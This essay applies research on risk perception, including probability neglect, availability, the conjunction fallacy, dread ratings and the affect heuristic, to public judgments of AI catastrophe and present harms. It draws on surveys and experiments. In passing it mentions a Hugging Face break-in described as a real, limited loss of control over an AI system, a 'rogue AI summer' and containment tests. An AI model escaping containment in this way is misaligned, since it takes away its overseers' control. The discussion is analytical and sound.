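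That answer may be reasonable for one person on one trip. Sunstein pointed out that a regulator has to think differently, because a risk of one in 500,000 is small enough for an individual to ignore but would kill 400 people in a population of 200 million. Likewise, each chatbot user can sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a psychiatric emergency, but a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect hundreds of such emergencies.

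A theory that predicts both panic and indifference can explain any reaction after the fact, so it is useful only if it also predicts when to expect each. Sunstein argued that people overreact when they can picture the worst case and it frightens them, and otherwise often treat the danger as nonexistent. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses another factor, how people learn about the risk. People who rely on their own experience tend to give rare events too little weight, because most of them have never seen one happen, while people who read a stated probability tend to give rare events too much weight. A recent disaster can reverse the effect of experience. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result, because driving is more dangerous.

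Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people who judge by experience will probably give it too little weight. People who have just read that a researcher puts its probability at 10% may give it too much, and the same person could make both errors in the same week. Experience of present harms varies from person to person. Most people who use a chatbot every day have never seen it harm anyone, but a family that has lost a child may give the danger more weight than its frequency alone would justify.

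### How likely extinction would have to be

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with a total of 2,147 people in the US and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but Americans typically said the chance would have to be about 30% for prevention to become society's highest priority. These answers don't fit probability neglect, which would lead people to want to prevent extinction at almost any cost, however unlikely they thought it was.

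Participants saw preventing extinction as a priority for society and thought it deserved much more money than it gets, but they ranked it as one of several important issues. Reasoned arguments did little to change this. In contrast, Schubert and colleagues found that a short reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad. It may be easier to persuade people that extinction would be terrible than to persuade them to put preventing it ahead of everything else.

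A threshold of 30% is very high by the standard of expected loss. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, and few other problems come close. The threshold also conflicts with the "big bang, low bar" principle that people should act on smaller probabilities when the stakes are larger. Probability weighting does not explain the high threshold, because it makes people give a 5% chance too much weight. Scope insensitivity could explain part of it. If the death of everyone feels only slightly worse than a large disaster, people will need a high probability of extinction before they rank it as the top priority.

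Other explanations are more sensible. A person might believe that the chance is 5% but doubt that spending more would reduce it, in which case the money could be better spent on other problems. People may also have good reason to distrust their own estimate, since they might have given a much lower figure if asked for odds instead of a percentage. A high threshold also protects people from what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss overrides every other concern.

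The 30% figure is unreliable as a precise threshold, because asking people how high a probability must be suggests to them that probability should matter. Some may then give an answer even though they would otherwise never have thought about probability. The study also asked about extinction from any cause, not specifically from AI.

### Paying to avoid extinction in a game

In another experiment, reported in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played a 100-round game for real money. The risk of "extinction" in a round was 2.5%, 5% or 10%. A player who went extinct lost the entire bonus built up so far and could not earn any more. Players could invest their earnings in protection, and every £0.02 invested halved the risk in the current round.

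These risks look small but add up quickly. A player who faced the lowest risk, 2.5%, in every round and never invested would have about an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds.

The best strategy is to invest more when the risk is higher, because halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points and halving a 2.5% risk removes only 1.25. If a player has £4 at stake, counting past winnings and likely future ones, paying another £0.02 to halve the remaining risk is worthwhile as long as that risk is above 1%, since halving a 1% risk saves 0.5% of £4, or £0.02. The player should therefore pay £0.04 when the risk starts at 2.5%, £0.06 when it starts at 5% and £0.08 when it starts at 10%, which leaves a risk of about 0.6% in each case.

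Participants invested too much against small risks and too little against larger ones. They also failed to adjust their investments properly during the game, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. People who notice probabilities but respond to them too weakly, as the weighting function predicts, would invest this way.

Losing a few pounds is not frightening, so strong emotion is an unlikely cause of these mistakes. The game was also simpler than real decisions about AI, because its rules fixed the probabilities and guaranteed that each payment would work. People still misallocated their money. Underinvesting in the larger risks is probably the mistake that matters more for real catastrophes.

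### Neglect or a high threshold for AI

A survey of 933 Australians, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), complicates the idea that people simply have a high threshold. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

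Australians may be more cautious than Americans, but the two surveys also asked different questions. Coleman and colleagues asked what it would take for extinction to come before every other problem. Noetel asked whether people would accept a risk that someone else creates, or wait in order to reduce it. Someone can refuse to live next to a badly run chemical plant without thinking that chemical safety is the country's most important issue.

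The refusal of a 1% risk is the most likely example of probability neglect in these results. Twenty more years of life for eight billion people is 160 billion years. If a catastrophe killed everyone, and people had 40 years left on average, a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 3.2 billion years. Counting only people now alive, the offered gain is about 50 times the expected loss, yet half of the respondents turned it down. Some may have reacted to the word "catastrophic" and ignored the 1%. Others may have considered future generations or doubted that AI companies would deliver the benefits. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

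Support for the ten-year delay is also hard to interpret, because a person who ignored the odds completely would probably support it too. Researchers could settle this by offering separate groups different reductions, such as from 50% to 5% or from 0.05% to 0.005%. If support stayed the same across the groups, people would be neglecting probability, whereas a sharp rise at some point would mean they were using a threshold.

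The results would also depend on whether researchers asked about feelings or choices. Sunstein describes a study of risky investments in which the odds affected how much people would pay but hardly affected how worried they said they were. A survey that asks only how much people worry about AI could therefore understate how much probability affects their decisions.

Overall, there is much better evidence that people respond too weakly to differences in probability than that they are too frightened of extinction to think about its probability. The evidence does not support the second idea, because most people do not want preventing extinction to be the top priority when its probability is 5%, as they would if they were that frightened. Responding too weakly to probability would make it hard for people to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of AI catastrophe from one in 10,000, even though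 that difference should largely decide how much to spend on preventing it. The same weakness affects how people judge present harms, since readers of a news story about one victim rarely learn whether such cases happen to one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

Sunstein considered it irrational to ignore a known probability, but thought that focusing on the worst case might be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. How far this excuses people who worry about AI catastrophe depends on whether estimates like Hubinger's 10% contain real information. Someone who accepts that figure could consistently want AI development to slow down, since 10% is far above the risk that half of the Australians rejected, and still put other problems first, since it is well below 30%.

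## Studies of memory, news and fiction: availability

### Letters and famous names

The name "availability" comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973), which reported ten studies. The two psychologists first tested whether people can judge how easily examples come to mind. Students had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of another category they could list in two minutes. Across the categories, their estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers students actually listed, so people can judge this ease quickly and fairly accurately.

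People can make mistakes when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The well-known example about the letter R comes from a study of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V), all more common as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of 152 people, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of the five. In a related study, paying people for accuracy made no difference. But the choice of letters makes human judgment look somewhat worse than it is, because only eight consonants are more common in third place. A person who guessed "first" for every consonant would usually be right.

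The study of famous names is more convincing, because Tversky and Kahneman controlled everything the students heard and knew the right answer, which nobody can do with the news. Students heard a recording of 39 names. In some versions 19 belonged to famous women and 20 to less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. Students who wrote down the names they remembered listed an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 students who instead judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

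### Causes of death and newspaper coverage

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for the same error in judgments about real dangers. In one experiment, 74 people estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000. The table shows the geometric means of that group's estimates, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

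| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths | Estimate divided by actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 0.77 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 |

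People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This can be explained without vivid memories, because people may have started from the benchmark they were given and adjusted too little. A second group, which received a much lower benchmark (1,000 deaths from electrocution), did give lower estimates for most causes.

Availability better explains the differences between causes of death that are about equally common. The group's estimate for homicide was about twice what the overall pattern would predict for a cause of that frequency, while its estimate for diabetes was about a third of the prediction. When psychologists write that people overestimate homicide, they mean relative to this pattern. The group's estimate for homicide was still less than half the true number.

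Newspapers were a plausible source of the error. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the local paper in Eugene, Oregon, and found reports of 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the count to two newspapers in 1979. They found about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*. According to the same passage, diseases kill almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, but the official rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92. Yudkowsky reports that the correlation between people's errors and selective reporting was .85 for one newspaper and .89 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

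Correlations this high are rare in psychology, but they do not show that newspapers caused the errors. Editors and readers are drawn to the same kinds of death, so a murder might stay in people's minds even if no newspaper covered it. The correlations also compare causes of death rather than people, so they cannot show whether daily newspaper readers made larger errors than people who never read one.

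Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They warned people that publicity and vivid memories distort such estimates, showed them earlier participants' wrong answers and asked them to do better. About 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% in a group that received no warning.

### The finding about dramatic deaths has not held up well

Textbooks have repeated for decades that people overestimate how common dramatic deaths are because the media overreport them. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reexamined the original figures and searched for later studies that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death. There were only two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland.

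The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three datasets, but people overestimated dramatic deaths relative to quiet ones only in the American data from the 1970s. The combined results were about seven times as probable if drama had no effect on people's errors as if it had one. Most of the other studies Pachur found, which had collected people's estimates but no data on media coverage, also showed no difference in errors between dramatic and quiet deaths.

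The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor of their estimates. Pachur concludes that people rely on examples that come to mind, but may set aside the ones they know only from the media. This supports the availability heuristic but not the claim that the news routinely distorts it. The evidence is limited because Pachur compared the rank order of the causes, which can miss errors in the size of the estimates, and because the German and Swiss samples had only 45 and 85 people.

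The news may still affect how much people worry, and worry matters more for AI priorities than guesses about death rates. The research is mixed. One study found that differences in perceived risk between Americans and Hungarians matched the news coverage in their countries. Another, which followed changes over time, found no link between coverage and perceived risk.

The coverage itself is much less in doubt. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* compared 14 causes of death with articles from major American newspapers between 1999 and 2020 and found the same preference for sensational risks. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) summarizes a comparison of causes of death with stories from the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News, which also found this preference. News is supposed to cover unusual events. Our World in Data's *Does the news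 reflect what we die from* does not argue that coverage should match the death statistics exactly, but a reader who treats the news as a sample of what happens will still be misled.

Pachur's result leaves open whether people discount indirect sources when they have no others. This matters for AI because people may know somebody who lost savings to a voice-cloning scam, but they can judge the risk of extinction only from the news, arguments and fiction.

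### Floods and the worst case people remember

Many people who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies make it cost far less than the average loss. Yudkowsky connects this to the geographer Robert Kates's 1962 observation that people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. In Kates's account, a family whose cellar has flooded twice prepares for another flooded cellar and has trouble imagining water in the bedrooms.

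Dams can make this worse by preventing the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger, so people take fewer precautions. Suppose a town used to suffer $1 million in damage every year. It builds a dam, people build houses on the dry land below it, and once every 50 years a flood too large for the dam does $100 million in damage. The average loss has doubled to $2 million a year, but most residents will go decades without seeing a flood. Yudkowsky cites research by Burton and colleagues that found average yearly damage did rise after dams and levees were built.

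People may refuse insurance for reasons other than memory. Some householders may be unable to afford the premium, others may expect the government to help after a disaster, and some may treat any small probability as zero. Kates's observation is more specific, because it links the size of the loss that people prepare for to the size of the last one.

If the same thing happens with AI, people who have mainly seen wrong answers, fake images and scams will treat these as roughly the worst that AI can do. Safety measures that stop most small failures could then act like a dam, removing the reminders but not the largest danger. People would underestimate both catastrophic risk and present harms larger than any they have seen, such as a fraud that empties thousands of bank accounts in one night.

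### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

People can draw examples from imagination as well as memory. Tversky and Kahneman argued that when an event seems too unusual for past cases to be relevant, people try to construct a scenario that leads to it. The event seems probable if a compelling scenario comes easily, and nearly impossible if none comes to mind. They suggested, from familiar experience rather than an experiment, that many people who watch a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war will briefly consider such a war more likely.

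In a 1978 study, John Carroll tested the idea by asking people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory considered it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory, though imagining an outcome gave neither group new information about the voters.

Adding details to a forecast can also make it more believable, even though it makes the forecast less likely to come true. Yudkowsky describes an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, with professional analysts at a congress on forecasting. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the same break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together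 cannot be more probable than the break alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

People can make the same mistake when deciding how much to pay for insurance. In another experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average they offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and $7.44 to cover the entire trip. They offered the most for the policy that covered the least, presumably because the word "flight", unlike "trip", brought a specific attack to mind.

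Yudkowsky attributes conjunction errors mainly to representativeness rather than availability. People using this heuristic judge how likely something is by how well it fits a typical case. Both heuristics make a good story seem more likely, and their effects on AI forecasts are hard to tell apart.

This research applies to forecasts like *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. It describes the development of AI month by month, with named fictional companies, and humanity dies out in one of its two endings. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. If a story needs seven steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 48% chance. People tend to overestimate such probabilities.

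But Yudkowsky points out that extinction could happen in other ways, including ones nobody has thought of, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen. If there were seven independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 52%. A reader of a detailed scenario may therefore put too much probability on that scenario and too little on all the other routes, so reading it could raise or lower their overall estimate of the chance of extinction. Similarly, an official who explains in detail how five separate safeguards will prevent a disaster may sound convincing, even though the failure of any one of them might be enough to cause it.

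A scenario can also correct an estimate that was too low. Someone who has never thought of a way software could harm people outside a computer may dismiss the danger for that reason alone, so hearing one plausible example gives them useful information. The scenarios in Carroll's study gave participants no such information, because everybody already knew how a candidate could win an election.

### Availability cascades

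Timur Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein extended availability from individuals to whole societies in a 1999 article. They described an "availability cascade", in which a belief gains plausibility because people keep hearing it, and people keep hearing it because it has gained plausibility. It can develop like this:

1. Something happens that is easy to describe and picture. Activists, companies or officials with an interest in the subject publicize it. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.
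2. People who know little about the danger hear others express concern and reasonably take this as evidence. They repeat the concern, and the next listeners hear it from more people.
3. Some people have doubts but keep them quiet, or express more concern than they feel, because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous.
4. All this talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely, which produces more talk and more coverage.
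5. Politicians respond to the public concern. Their hearings and laws are news too, and a new law looks like official confirmation.

Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They argued that public alarm about it in the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence of harm to residents' health.

The dispute over recombinant DNA in the same decade is closer to the one over AI, because it began with scientists' warnings about their own research. At first people praised the scientists as responsible. Then speculation took over, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and in many discussions people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Eventually people attacked the scientists who had raised the alarm.

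A cascade can also spread complacency. Sunstein wrote in The New Republic that when people in a social network assure one another that nothing can go badly wrong, the mood can spread and lead them to ignore serious dangers. An AI company where everybody expects the next model to be fine and doubters risk looking disloyal would meet the conditions in steps 2 and 3.

Rising concern is not enough to identify a cascade, since concern also rises when many people independently discover a real problem. To tell the difference, one has to ask how much evidence each new person adds. If ten families sue over chatbots and each has its own chat logs, they provide ten pieces of evidence of varying quality, while ten articles about the same log provide only one. Similarly, a safety researcher who agrees with Coxon after working on the same models adds some evidence, but a celebrity who shares his post adds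 almost none. Kuran and Sunstein's theory is useful for asking these questions but not for answering them, and it is easy to call any concern one doesn't share a cascade.

### Asking people to name causes of extinction

If availability affects views on AI, it matters whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction. The simplest test is to ask them about extinction without offering a list of answers.

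Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. They estimated that 25% would name asteroids or other cosmic events, 10% natural disasters, and 9% AI.

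The figure for pandemics is what one would expect from memory, since the survey took place in the summer of 2024 and everybody could remember COVID-19. Personal memory doesn't explain the figure for cosmic events, which more than twice as many people named as named AI, although no living person has seen an asteroid destroy a city. Such events are evidently easy to recall anyway, probably partly because people know how the dinosaurs died out and have seen disaster films.

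AI has plenty of disaster films too, but they seem to have had less effect. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and after four decades of hostile machines on screen, AI was at only 9%. If fiction were enough to make extinction by AI come readily to mind, the number should have been much higher. Perhaps people remember the films but discount them as fiction, just as Pachur thinks they set aside deaths they know only from the media.

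A low figure does not mean that people reject the idea. In an earlier YouGov poll that listed AI among the possible answers, about 17% chose it. The pattern was reversed for climate change, which 58% named in the open question and 38% chose in the poll. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction from AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but worry about sounding silly.

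An American survey series shows how quickly this can change. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of these risks, has asked nearly the same open question of 300 participants at a time. It published the latest figure in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, after the summer of 2026. The margins of error in the table are calculated on the assumption that each sample was random.

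| Survey | Named AI among three causes | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce an increase from 24% to 34%, but the samples were small, and the real increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and may follow technology more closely than other Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory itself calls the method rough and does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. The trend is more informative because the method stayed the same.

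The question measures awareness only loosely. Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's earlier post on the 24% result objected that a person may know all about AI risk and still consider three other dangers more likely. Of two people who both name AI, one may put its probability at 30% and the other at one in a million. And because the list has only three places, AI can gain one just because people have become less worried about pandemics. These problems are minor for a study of availability, which aims to find out what comes to mind, but they matter a great deal to anyone who reads the answers as levels of concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing people.

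### Vivid events in 2025 and 2026

Both camps can point to memorable events. The present-harms camp has the lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users, and the catastrophic-risk camp has Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in.

These events make different things easy to recall. A lawsuit over a death describes the harm itself, if its allegations are true, while a resignation is a warning. The break-in falls between the two because it was a real but limited loss of control over an AI system, and people would have to imagine the remaining steps to a catastrophe. By Tversky and Kahneman's account, it should make a catastrophe easier to imagine, since one of the steps has already happened.

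In both cases, the news leaves out the uneventful outcomes people need to judge how often things go wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the writer Richard Bach on a young couple terrified of their first flight in a small plane. They had read about crashes, but no newspaper had ever told them about a plane that took off and landed safely. Likewise, journalists don't report on a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot and is fine, or on a security test in which the model stays contained. Present harms without a dramatic moment, such as a hiring program that ranks some applicants too low, are as easy to overlook as deaths from diabetes.

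It is hard to establish how much these events changed what people think. Coxon's post spread widely, with 110 million views, but a view only means that the post appeared on somebody's screen. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that rapid progress in AI and heavy coverage of "the rogue AI summer" raised its latest figure, but it presents this as a personal impression. Its last two surveys were months apart, with new models, break-ins, lawsuits and political speeches about AI in between, so comparing them can show that answers changed but not which of these events changed them. The Observatory also asks only about extinction, so its figures cannot show whether the lawsuits made deaths linked to chatbots come to mind more easily.

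More frequent surveys would help show how news affects people's answers. If a poll is under way when a researcher resigns, people who answered the day before can be compared with those who answered the day after, as long as the two groups are otherwise similar. A sudden jump in answers about AI, with no change in answers about asteroids, would be good evidence that the resignation had an effect. Weekly polls could show whether the effect lasted a month later, when people were reading about something else.

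Even a clear effect would not prove that availability had misled anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face is memorable, but it is also evidence about what AI systems can do, and people who had never heard of such a thing had good reason to revise their estimates of the risk. To separate the effect of vividness from that of evidence, researchers would need to have some people read a dramatic story about an incident and others read a dry technical summary with the same facts. If the story raised people's estimates more, the difference would come from its vividness.

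## Rating studies of hazards: dread and the unknown

People fear some hazards more than others that kill far more people, and vivid stories do not fully explain why. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues looked for an explanation in the characteristics of the hazards, asking people whether each risk was voluntary, whether anyone could control it and how often an accident would be fatal. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric paradigm and have since used it to study fears of bird flu, genetically modified food and other hazards.

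### From nine scales to two factors

The 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues covered 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, skiing and food coloring. The participants were 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, in Oregon. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. The procedure has five steps:

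1. Participants rank the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They give the least risky item a 10 and number the others in proportion, so an item that seems twice as risky gets a 20. A separate group does the same for benefits.
2. Everyone says whether the current risk of each item is acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.
3. Everyone rates each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as voluntary to involuntary and old to new.
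4. The researchers average the ratings, which leaves nine numbers for each hazard.
5. They run a factor analysis on these averages.

Factor analysis finds groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. For example, if people tend to rate new hazards as poorly understood, one factor can replace the separate scales for newness and understanding.

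The table shows some of the 2013 averages. The bottom row is the risk of dying from step 1.

| Quality, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Controllable through skill or care | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Causes gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Certain to be fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
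| Delayed in its effects | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| **Perceived risk (lowest possible: 10)** | **64** | **50** | **20** |

In both studies, two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in the nine scales. Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* popularized them as dread risk and unknown risk. By then, dread risk also included an unfair split between those who bear the risk and those who benefit.

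People's risk rankings of the hazards hardly changed in 35 years. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.83, and handguns, nuclear power and smoking ranked highest in 2013.

Of the two factors, only dread made a hazard seem more dangerous. In the 2013 data, people gave a hazard a risk number about 4 points higher for each additional unit on the dread factor, and about 4 points lower for each additional unit on the unknown factor. They gave high numbers to familiar causes of death such as smoking and low ones to food coloring, whose effects they knew much less about.

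### How experts and laypeople rated the same hazards

*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 follow-up, compared three groups of laypeople with a group of risk experts. Experts' ratings tracked annual deaths so closely that experts seemed to take "risk" to mean much the same as deaths per year. Laypeople's ratings were only moderately related to annual deaths. League members and students ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of the 30 items, while experts considered it much less risky. Experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than laypeople did.

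Some of this gap was a disagreement about facts. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. (That figure counts only prompt deaths and so leaves out people who would die of cancer years later.)

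The rest of the gap came from what each group counted as risk. Experts and laypeople gave similar ratings on the nine scales, so the experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But they didn't count these qualities when they judged its risk, and none of the scales predicted their risk numbers. For League members and students, ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk numbers almost perfectly.

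Whether experts worry less than the public depends on the hazard. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon. Experts and residents often agree about hurricanes, especially where hurricanes are common.

### Where AI falls on the two factors

The same scales are a reasonable starting point for studying fear of AI. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 hazards, including AI. The nine ratings for each hazard explained 82% of the differences between hazards in how risky people considered them on average.

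Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) examined AI in more detail in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. The scores in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of passwords and bank details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
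| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored by far the highest for unknown risk, average for dread and second-lowest for overall risk. People who dreaded AI more tended to consider it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who found it more unknown did not (−0.05). This matches the American finding that dread raises perceived risk and unfamiliarity does not.

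These results are weak evidence about fear of catastrophe. The questionnaire described generative AI as software that produces text, images and videos, and gave ChatGPT as an example. It described phishing and identity theft as crimes. The workers were therefore comparing a product they might use every day with things that criminals do to people, and nothing in the description suggested loss of control or extinction. "Generative AI" could get a mild rating from someone who is terrified of superintelligence. The survey is also older than the chatbot lawsuits and break-ins of 2026. (An IT company, Laus Informatica, paid for the research and employs one of its authors, but Carbone and colleagues state that it had no role in the design or the analysis.)

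AI may not stay unfamiliar for long. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but people still dreaded it. If AI follows the same path, people will get used to chatbots without dreading a loss of control over AI any less.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, used specific scenarios instead of a general label. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, from AI that creates many jobs to AI that considers humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of them on likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad they would be overall. On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and better overall than the public did.

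The two groups also weighed risk differently. For the public, risk counted half as much as benefit in the overall judgment, and for experts only a third as much. Leaving out the other details of the statistical model, this means:

overall value = benefit − w × risk

Here w, the weight given to risk, is 1/2 for the public and 1/3 for experts. Suppose an expert and a member of the public agree that a development has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 3. The member of the public values it at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the expert values it at 2 − 1 = 1, twice as much. In practice, experts and the public often disagree about the risk and benefit too, which widens the gap.

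### The affect heuristic

The experts may have rated AI more favorably because they like it. The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge risks and benefits by an overall good or bad feeling. People tend to think a technology is useful and safe if they like it, and useless and dangerous if they don't. But judgments of risk and benefit should be independent or even rise together, since few people would tolerate a technology with high risks and no benefits.

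In the best-known experiment on this, Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and their opinion of the other changed too. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each technology and then rated them again. The table shows the average change in ratings of whichever the text had not discussed, risks or benefits.

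| What the text said | Predicted effect | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | Benefit seems lower | Benefit −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit seems higher | Benefit +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk seems lower | Risk −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk seems higher | Risk −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was that learning a technology was less useful did not make people think it was more dangerous, perhaps because they know that useless things are often harmless.

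The replication succeeded and was much larger than most studies in this field, but it did not show that feelings cause the effect. Efendić and colleagues point out that reasoning could produce the same pattern, or that people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The pattern also depends on how researchers test for it. When Fox-Glassman and Weber compared average ratings across their 30 hazards, perceived risk and perceived benefit were unrelated.

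Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found that people who see more social risk in AI tend to see less social value in it, as the affect heuristic would predict. The heuristic also predicts that people who enjoy working on AI will underestimate its dangers. The experts in Brauner and colleagues' survey fit this prediction, but they would also fit it if they knew more than the public, or if people who consider AI dangerous tend to choose other careers. And the heuristic cannot explain why Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, considers extinction a serious possibility.

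If people judged AI only by the affect heuristic, that is, by their general feeling about it, those angry about deepfakes and biased hiring software would also be more worried about extinction, because the same bad feeling would raise their estimates of both risks. Enthusiasts would be relaxed about both. People who are furious about present harms but dismiss extinction as a fantasy must therefore be relying on something besides a general dislike of AI, such as a belief that the technology is much less capable than its makers say.

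### Driving after September 2001

Rating studies record people's answers to a questionnaire. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked at American traffic data from after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to find out whether dread changes what people do. He uses "dread risk" for an unlikely event that kills many people at once, which is narrower than Slovic's dread factor. He reasoned that if people drove instead of flying, more of them would have died on the roads.

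*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) covered the last three months of 2001. Passenger miles by air fell sharply, while miles driven rose by nearly 3%, with the largest increases on rural interstate highways. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, 353 more people died on the roads than the average for the same months in the previous five years. That was more than the 266 who died on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), Gigerenzer extended the analysis to a full year and estimated about 1,600 additional deaths.

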